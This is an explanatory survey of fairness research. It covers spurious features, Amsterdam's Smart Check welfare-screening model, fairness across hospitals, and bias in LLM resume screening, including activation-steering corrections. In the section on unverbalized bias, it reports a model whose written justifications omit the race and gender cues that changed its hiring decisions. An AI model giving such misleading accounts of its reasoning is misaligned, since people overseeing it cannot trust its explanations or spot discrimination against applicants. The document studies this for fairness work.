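NP-hardness means only that some cases are hard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, show that the difficulty can also arise in randomly generated data. In their datasets, a single stable pattern is hidden among many features. An exhaustive search can find it from a manageable amount of data, but no fast algorithm can, provided that a related problem of finding sparse patterns is hard. They state that they assume this hardness rather than derive it from established results. Most of the difficulty comes from this assumption, since the researchers start with a pattern that they assume is hard to find and then add a spurious feature that varies between environments.

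They also ran simulations on easier data, typically with 20 features, of which 4 were stable. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is practical at this size because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20. It is impractical for choosing 20 features from 1,000, because there are more than 10^41 ways to do so.

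Zhou and colleagues also examined how much the environments need to differ. In one version of their model, the amount of data needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E × γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that are stable, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how differently the environments affect the spurious features. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ cuts both to a quarter. If the environments don't differ at all in these effects, no amount of data is enough. A developer with records from five similar hospitals may therefore learn more from one very different hospital than from five more of the same kind.

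The number of environments still matters, because together they must expose every spurious feature. The general condition that Zhou and colleagues prove sufficient requires more environments than there are spurious dimensions, much like the earlier limit on invariant risk minimization. Fewer can be enough in favorable cases. In a simulation, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20%, about what random guessing would achieve, to 100%.

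The experiments on photographs are less conclusive. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy for invariant risk minimization rose from 74% to 86% when the environments were more diverse. But the more diverse setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, and the standard model improved more, from 68% to 84%.

Many practical cases are probably easier than the theory suggests. If the correlations between spurious features and the label clearly vary between environments, a developer can find and discard those features by calculating each feature's correlation in every environment. Zhou and colleagues think common benchmarks, including the colored digits and the bird photographs, roughly fit this description, so the computational barrier probably doesn't explain most failures on them.

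Discarding unstable features can also make a model less accurate. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in another. Ignoring the background protects a model if the correlation later reverses, but reduces its accuracy wherever the background still matches more than half the time. They propose a method with an adjustable penalty on features that make predictions vary, so a developer can balance this protection against the lost accuracy.

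### What a model uses

The theorem by Lin and colleagues is about which features are spurious in the world. It doesn't prevent anyone from finding out which features a particular model uses, for example by changing a feature and checking whether the predictions change.

A feature can be spuriously correlated with the label in the data without affecting the model. Nam and colleagues trained networks on images in which each digit nearly always had its own color. A network trained to classify the digit relied heavily on color and scored only 50.3% on test images where digit and color were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to classify the color scored 99.97% on such a test. Digit and color were equally correlated in both cases, so a developer who looked only for correlations in the data would have worried about both networks, although only the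 digit network relied on the spurious feature.

Conversely, knowing which features a model uses doesn't show whether it should use them. Recoloring the digits in Lin and colleagues' two datasets would show that the standard model relied on color in both, though doing so was correct in only one. Explanation tools have the same limit. When researchers added a watermark to ImageNet's test photographs, they could measure how much the models relied on it, but they knew it was a shortcut only because they already knew that a watermark doesn't make something a carton.

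## Do fairness gains last once a system is in use?

Developers measure fairness gains on old records, but the finished system is used on new people, and outsiders rarely learn how it then performs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence of how deployed public-sector systems behave. One of the best-documented cases is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. The city gave the model's code and documents to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, ran the journalists' tests on its own data and sent them the results.

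An earlier system for finding fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Amsterdam therefore had good reason to be careful. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

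### The first model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the initial screening. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Anyone with access can therefore see what raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

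The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None was a protected attribute, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city dropped age after a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected, though the council still wanted the project stopped.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labeled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model could have learned to do the same.

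Amsterdam first tried the model on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

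Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organizations do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The repair and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

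As in the loan example, such weights make features that reveal a person's group less useful for predicting the label, and nobody has to know which features those are. The weights can also be applied without knowing why the labels differed, which is a weakness. They would correct an error if staff had judged migrants too harshly, but would teach the model something false if the groups really differed.

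The repair seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same chance of being wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

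Before the reweighting, full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew afterwards. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

In mid-2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but according to the city's own accounts it started in April. The bias was now reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one.

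The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Either way, the city could not rule out discrimination. The official in charge of social affairs stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers took over the screening again, with no correction for their own bias.

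### Why the fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam judged its model by the false positive share, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by the number of people who should not be flagged, and the false discovery rate divides by everyone who was flagged. Lighthouse Reports published all three for the first model. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

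| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (share who deserved investigation) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate (share of those cases that the model flagged) | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. A flagged Dutch applicant was more likely than a flagged non-Dutch applicant to have done nothing wrong. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. By the city's chosen measure, the difference was only about 30%, because that measure also counts people who deserved investigation, and the non-Dutch group had more of them.

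The measures are connected. Call the base rate p, the false discovery rate FDR and the true positive rate TPR. The model correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group. For each correct flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones, so the wrongly flagged make up p × TPR × FDR / (1 − FDR) of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who should not be flagged, gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR.

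For the Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%. For the non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%.

Suppose the city had given both groups the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate. The last two factors would be equal, but the first would still be 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would therefore be about 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one. Equalizing the error rates instead would make the false discovery rates differ. If the model flagged 50% of the cases that deserved it and 30% of the innocent ones in both groups, about 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, but only 29% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

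Alexandra Chouldechova proved this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model can't have equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates and equal false discovery rates all at once. (Strictly, the model must make some correct flags and some wrong ones. A model that never flags an innocent person escapes, even if it misses many real cases.)

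Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be positive cases. Positive cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should negative cases. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

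The theorems don't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. If the city had cancelled a random quarter of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, the differences between the two groups, in percentage points, would have changed as follows.

| Gap between the groups | First model | After cancelling a quarter of the flags |
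|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and none grows, but the model misses a quarter of the real cases it used to catch among non-Dutch applicants, and the lottery would be hard to defend in public. Although the theorems rule out closing every gap completely, a model that is far from the limit they set can improve on several measures together.

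### What reversed the bias?

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, for the reason given above, or the applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023. Human judgment may also have contributed, because staff decided which flagged applications deserved investigation. If they were more lenient toward Dutch applicants, more flags on Dutch applicants would count as wrong. The pilot's biases ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier ones, but that could be a coincidence.

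The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of them overall. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. Two groups with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. These numbers are assumed, but they suggest why the city could call its analysis inconclusive while journalists saw a clear reversal.

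Part of the trouble came from the unusual training data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low for real applicants, because far fewer of them deserved investigation than the training data implied. For example, if 7% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation and the model kept the error rates in the table, it would flag 27% of Dutch applicants, and 89% of those flags would be wrong. The pilot evidently went better than that, since its flags were about as reliable as the caseworkers' had been. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of investigations.

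A lower base rate probably does not explain the reversal, though. Suppose the repair had brought the false positive share to 13.7% in both groups, at the base rates in the table. The false positive rates would then be 26% for Dutch and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rate in both groups fell to 7% and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 24% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch ones. The bias would again be against non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what the pilot found. The example also shows that a model can become unfair by the city's measure even if it treats every kind of applicant the same way as before.

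Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they relied on totals that the city calculated. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, such as gender or nationality, so they can't show bias against a combined group such as migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might leave that kind of bias in place. The city also failed to reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding, although the overall pattern was the same.

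Smart Check is therefore good evidence that a successful repair on past data is little guarantee of fairness in use, but it is weak evidence about why such repairs fail. The cause of the original bias should have been relatively easy to find, because anyone could read the model's 15 features and their effects. Yet the city corrected the association with nationality without addressing its source, and never traced the bias to particular features or labels.

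### Moving a medical model

Researchers can study the same problem in a more controlled way by training a model on one set of patients and testing it on another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) did this twice in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*.

Their first model identified skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on about 12,000 cases from clinics in two US states and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On other US patients, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it was 12.86 points. The researchers had applied no mitigation, so the model lost fairness it had seemed to have from the start, and testing only on US patients would not have revealed the loss.

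The second model used a patient's first day of hospital records to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from two heart units in the same hospital. Accuracy differed between age groups by up to about 7 points in both groups of units. They then adjusted the model's outputs to satisfy equalized odds across age groups.

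The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but the adjusted model had a gap of 11.4 points in the heart units. The gap in equalized odds, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell almost to zero in the general units but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the heart units, so patients there would have been treated more equally without the adjustment. Adjusting for demographic parity instead also worked almost perfectly in the general units but brought no improvement in the heart units.

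The likely reason is that the two places had different biases of the same size. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than patients of other ages in the general units and better ones in the heart units. A correction that favors them in the general units would add to their advantage in the heart units. Something similar could have happened in Amsterdam, but nobody has the data to check.

Schrouff and colleagues also set out when a model that meets a fairness measure in one place will still meet it in another. Equalized odds still holds if people in the same group with the same outcome have the same mix of features in both places. In the loan example, people in group B who repay would need to have the same mix of features in both cities, although one city could have more of them. Demographic parity still holds if the mix of features within each group stays the same. The false discovery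 rate is less stable than equalized odds because it changes with the base rate even when the error rates don't.

They tested these conditions by drawing a diagram of what causes what and checking each part for changes, after adjusting for the parts that influence it. Almost everything had changed in the skin data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40, and had less eczema and psoriasis and more sun damage. Older women with one common growth had a median of five pictures rather than three. In the intensive care data, patients' ages, sexes, other illnesses and treatments all differed, probably because of the reason for admission, which the model didn't receive.

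This weakens the idea that diagnosis is what developers lack. The researchers could describe in some detail what had changed, but the available methods still could not guarantee fairness. Methods with proofs of fairness mostly assume that only one thing changes, such as patients' ages. One such method would have had to discard every feature in the intensive care model.

### How often do the gains carry over?

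Two models are too few to show how common this is. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined), and each used either standard training or one of five mitigation or generalization methods. The earlier finding that models which encode more demographic information tend to have larger fairness gaps comes from this study.

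Mitigation worked well in Boston. The standard model's rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close that gap with little change in how well the model ranked patients.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on pooled X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that diagnosed well in Boston also tended to diagnose well elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the two was 0.98 when fairness was measured between age groups. For a collapsed lung, it was −0.50 when fairness was measured between groups defined by both race and sex, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations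 of task and demographic attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

Choosing the fairest model in Boston was therefore a reasonable way to get a fair one elsewhere in half of the combinations, but in nearly a third it was worse than ignoring fairness. These results complement the intensive care experiment, because a correlation doesn't measure how many percentage points of improvement remain.

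Fairness gains may not last partly because moving a model to a new setting can increase its errors more for one group than another. One standard model, trained in California to recognize X-rays with no disease, wrongly classified sick men and women as disease-free at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Removing all bias in California might not have prevented the gap in Boston.

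The measures conflicted here too. Among models for the same "no disease" task, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 for race and sex combined to −0.85 for age.

Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose a model without data from the new site, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original site. Adversarial training, which removes such information, also transferred best of the methods they tried. A plausible explanation is that the link between demographics and disease varies from place to place, so a model that relies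 on it less is less affected by the change.

This advice has limits, because sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, and a model that ignores it will make worse predictions. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment used similarly altered data for training and testing, so the warning is about the removal itself and doesn't contradict what Yang and colleagues found about moving models between hospitals.

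### More data from more places

An obvious remedy is to train on patients from several hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group.

The results varied by group. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital made predictions more accurate overall and for white and Black patients, but less accurate for patients recorded as "other". At a second hospital, overall accuracy improved, but Black patients sometimes got significantly worse predictions. This could happen even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

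Tan and colleagues looked for a rule that would tell developers which data to add. They tried choosing the source with the largest share of the group they wanted to help, the most patients from that group, or the patients most similar to those at the target hospital. None of these criteria reliably predicted an improvement. They found it more informative to compare how often the model predicted the outcome for a group with how often the outcome occurred. When added data narrowed the gap between the two, the model became more accurate for minority groups.

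Their best results came from combining new data with calibration, which adjusts the finished model's probabilities to match actual outcomes. Calibration takes fairly little work, but it needs recent outcomes from the hospital where the model will be used. Schrouff and colleagues also recommend collecting data early from the places where developers expect to deploy a model, and monitoring its fairness afterwards.

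Such checks are still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognizes standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the software at a center that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there was typically about 6 percentage points lower. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None of the 78 validated a mitigation method prospectively, on newly enrolled patients.

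## Does bias removal hold up in large language models?

Language software can pass one test of bias and fail another even when it is used in the same setting. An early example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings are learned from ordinary text and pick up its stereotypes. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by subtracting the list for "she" from the list for "he" and checking how far the word lay along the resulting direction. To remove the bias, they took out the part of each list that lay along that direction for words such as "nurse", whose definitions don't specify a gender.

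*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods of this kind. Both worked by the usual measure, in that "nurse" was no longer closer to words like "she" than to words like "he". But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because erasing one component hardly changes the distances between most words. When software sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias in 92.5% of cases for one method and 85.6% for the other, compared with an almost perfect match before debiasing. A program that screens resumes could therefore still use stereotypically male words to learn to prefer men. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

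### Hiring tests with realistic details

Employers now use large language models to screen resumes. Researchers test these models for bias by giving them the same resume under different names. In early tests, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the measured bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (June 2025), Karvonen and Marks examined whether such instructions still work when the prompt contains details that a real employer might include.

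The researchers took 111 real resumes from IT workers and varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With a short, generic job prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in four open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and change. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap rose to 11 points in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and some single instructions left gaps of up to 15.

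The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, the gap under the Meta prompt disappeared. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who ran only the first test would have thought that written reasoning solved the problem.

Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language. They saw the same pattern with a prompt about Palantir, a data-analysis company. So they knew which additions to the prompt brought out the bias, but not which features of those additions did so.

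The open models also showed bias when the researchers removed names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. These models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that a correction for race, described below, shrank this gap too.

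### Reasons that leave out race

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether a reader could have noticed the bias from the models' justifications. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with a longer form of reasoning it had been trained to use. It favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 resumes changed with the candidate's apparent identity. Its reasoning never cited race or gender in those cases.

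In one example, the model evaluated the same resume under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, its reasoning included praise for the candidate's 20 years of experience and a note that the format could be more polished. But it recommended interviewing Williams "despite some format issues" and rejected Baker partly for an "outdated resume format". Either justification would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

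This is an unverbalized bias, a factor that changes a language model's decisions but does not appear in its written reasoning. The researchers found it by comparing the two versions, but they had to suspect race or gender first. Automated searches for unverbalized biases are meant to remove that requirement.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and every layer represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Their correction has four steps.

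1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction. The researchers also divide each number by how much it normally varies, then scale the result to length 1. Call this direction **u**.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint, *b*.
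4. When the model reads a real resume, replace each activation **v** with

**v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**,

where **v**·**u** is the position of **v** along the direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that the averages for the two groups lie at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. The correction moves every activation to 4 along this direction, whether it started at 1 or 5.5, and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The model can then no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. A cruder method moves every activation to 0, which in this example is far from where either group normally lies. When the researchers tried that, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

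Applying the midpoint correction for race and gender together, at every layer and every word, reduced the gaps in the four open models, usually to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. These results include the college test and a prompt that combined a description of General Motors with the top-10% rule.

This is an explicit method because the developer still has to name the attribute and supply examples of both groups. Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), and a bias against older or disabled applicants could survive the method. But the developer doesn't have to know which parts of a resume reveal the attribute. A direction learned from other signals of race also worked when the signal was a college name, a proxy that a developer could easily overlook.

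The table shows how much bias removal lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure general ability, and how it changed the number of candidates they accepted in the detailed hiring test.

| | Exam score before | Exam score after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
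| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to removing bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's rate. If the model had closed a 12-point racial gap only by accepting more white candidates, its overall acceptance rate would have risen by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would have added another 6. The correction probably also made the model more likely to accept any candidate, which matters to an employer with few interview slots.

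The method also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model through an online service can't apply it. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't test it on the three commercial models.

### When the correction doesn't transfer

Similar methods have been less reliable. In April 2025, Nguyen and Tan studied two much smaller models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. One, Gemma 2B, admitted 62% of university applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names.

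They scored bias from 0 to 50 by how much the model's decisions varied between equally qualified applicants from four racial groups. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score for admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. An instruction that disavowed affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only by levelling down, because the model then rejected every applicant.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for the part of the model's activations that represented race. They searched for a set of 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, in which swapping two applicants' values would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. Replacing the values in those dimensions with an average over all races cut the bias by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. The dimensions found for admissions also worked for hiring. But when the admissions profiles were written as bulleted lists instead of paragraphs,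 the same correction reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

Karvonen and Marks knew about this failure and deliberately derived their directions from invented scenarios, then tested them on real resumes. Their correction may have transferred better because larger models represent race more consistently, or because adjusting one direction disturbs a model less than overwriting 500 dimensions. The reason is unclear because neither team tried both methods on the same model.

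Research on steering vectors offers indirect evidence. These are also differences between average activations, but developers add them to a model's activations to encourage a behavior, such as honesty. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), investigated why steering works well for some behaviors and badly for others. On some examples, it does nothing or has the opposite effect. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the two groups of activations used to compute the vector were clearly separated along its direction. The tests used an older model, Llama 2 7B, and 36 sets of questions about behavior and personality.

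Race and gender may therefore be easier cases, since names and pronouns signal them clearly. A preference for a certain writing style might not correspond to any single direction. Braun also derived vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So a direction can be useful without being the only one that carries the information, much as Gonen and Goldberg found for gender in word embeddings.

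### Removing the bias but keeping the knowledge

A model sometimes needs demographic knowledge, for example to recognize an unfamiliar name as a woman's when translating into a language with grammatical gender. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could remove stereotypes without removing that knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable theme. They asked Gemma-2 9B to match names with a race or gender, which requires demographic knowledge, and to match occupations with a race or gender, which invites stereotypes. They measured stereotyping by how far the answers for each occupation were from an even split.

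Switching off the features that contributed most to matching names with races reduced racial stereotyping by 34% and name-recognition accuracy by about 2%. The equivalent change for gender reduced stereotyping by only 6% and slightly increased accuracy. So stereotyping can be partly separated from name recognition, although much of the stereotyping remained.

The same method of choosing features failed for education. The model had to say which degree each occupation requires, and the researchers compared its answers with US employment statistics. After the change, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for far too many occupations, and its divergence from the statistics grew by 75.5%. Choosing features by how closely their activity correlated with education levels reduced the divergence by 31%. A developer could not have predicted this failure from the successful race experiment, and would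 have needed to try both methods and measure the results.

Finding the parts of a model that respond to an attribute also does not show which parts cause a bias. In *Fairness Pruning* (July 2026), Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and switched off the neurons whose activity changed most. They reported that switching off at most 40 neurons in a small Llama model preserved 99.5% of its general ability, but bias rose in some tests and fell in others. Their score measured how strongly a neuron responded to the change of word, not whether it pushed the model toward or away from the stereotype, so they had switched off neurons of both kinds.

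### Implicit bias after alignment training

The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks don't show that language models favor Black people and women in general. Companies give their models further training, called alignment training, to make them helpful and discourage harmful answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested eight models trained this way in spring 2024. When questions on a standard bias benchmark gave too little information to answer, one of the models, GPT-4, correctly said so 98% of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype.

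The researchers then adapted a psychological test of implicit bias, meaning associations that people may hold without endorsing them. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels beside each. For the names Julia and Ben and a list of wedding and office words, the score is

(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1.

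If five of Julia's seven words are about weddings and five of Ben's seven are about offices, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. The score is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is complete. Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes across the eight models taken together. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

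GPT-4's recommendations showed a similar pattern. The researchers had it describe a Black and a white job candidate, then suggest which one should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. It more often suggested the white candidate for the executive job. GPT-4 had to choose between two people, whereas Karvonen and Marks had models judge one resume at a time. That difference could help explain the opposite results, though the two studies also tested mostly different models. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports another bias against Black people, triggered by African American English rather than by any mention of race.

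In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment training can make implicit bias worse. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. When they asked the model directly about statements that linked "black" with guilt, weapons or negative traits, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in word-association tests, the share of answers that made such links rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

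To find out why, they examined the activations of a smaller version of the model. After alignment training, this model represented "black" and "white" in the association test mainly as colors, so its training to avoid racism may not have applied. When the researchers inserted activations from a prompt that was clearly about race, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They therefore recommend making models more aware of race, which is the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks did.

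The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the association test may not reveal much about how models treat people. If the model reads "black" as a color, it may link the word with unpleasant things partly because of color symbolism, such as black for mourning. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share was 38.5%, which is on the other side of neutral and consistent with the hiring results. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that psychologists have long disputed what the original test measures in humans. It also reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces implicit bias, but only selectively.

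### Newer models

The direction of racial hiring bias in language models seems to have changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved the white-named candidate 2.1 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a large field experiment with US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

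Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the bias in the original training text and later became more precise. That is plausible, but their evidence for 2023 comes from a single model, and their evidence for a recent return to neutrality comes largely from GPT-5.4-mini. Their prompt gave the company's name, job title and location, but did not describe the company's culture or demand only the best candidates. Since those additions brought out the bias in 2025, GPT-5.4-mini might not remain neutral if they were included.

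The average gaps also understate how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total), but most of these differences canceled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points. An applicant from any group could still be rejected because of their name.

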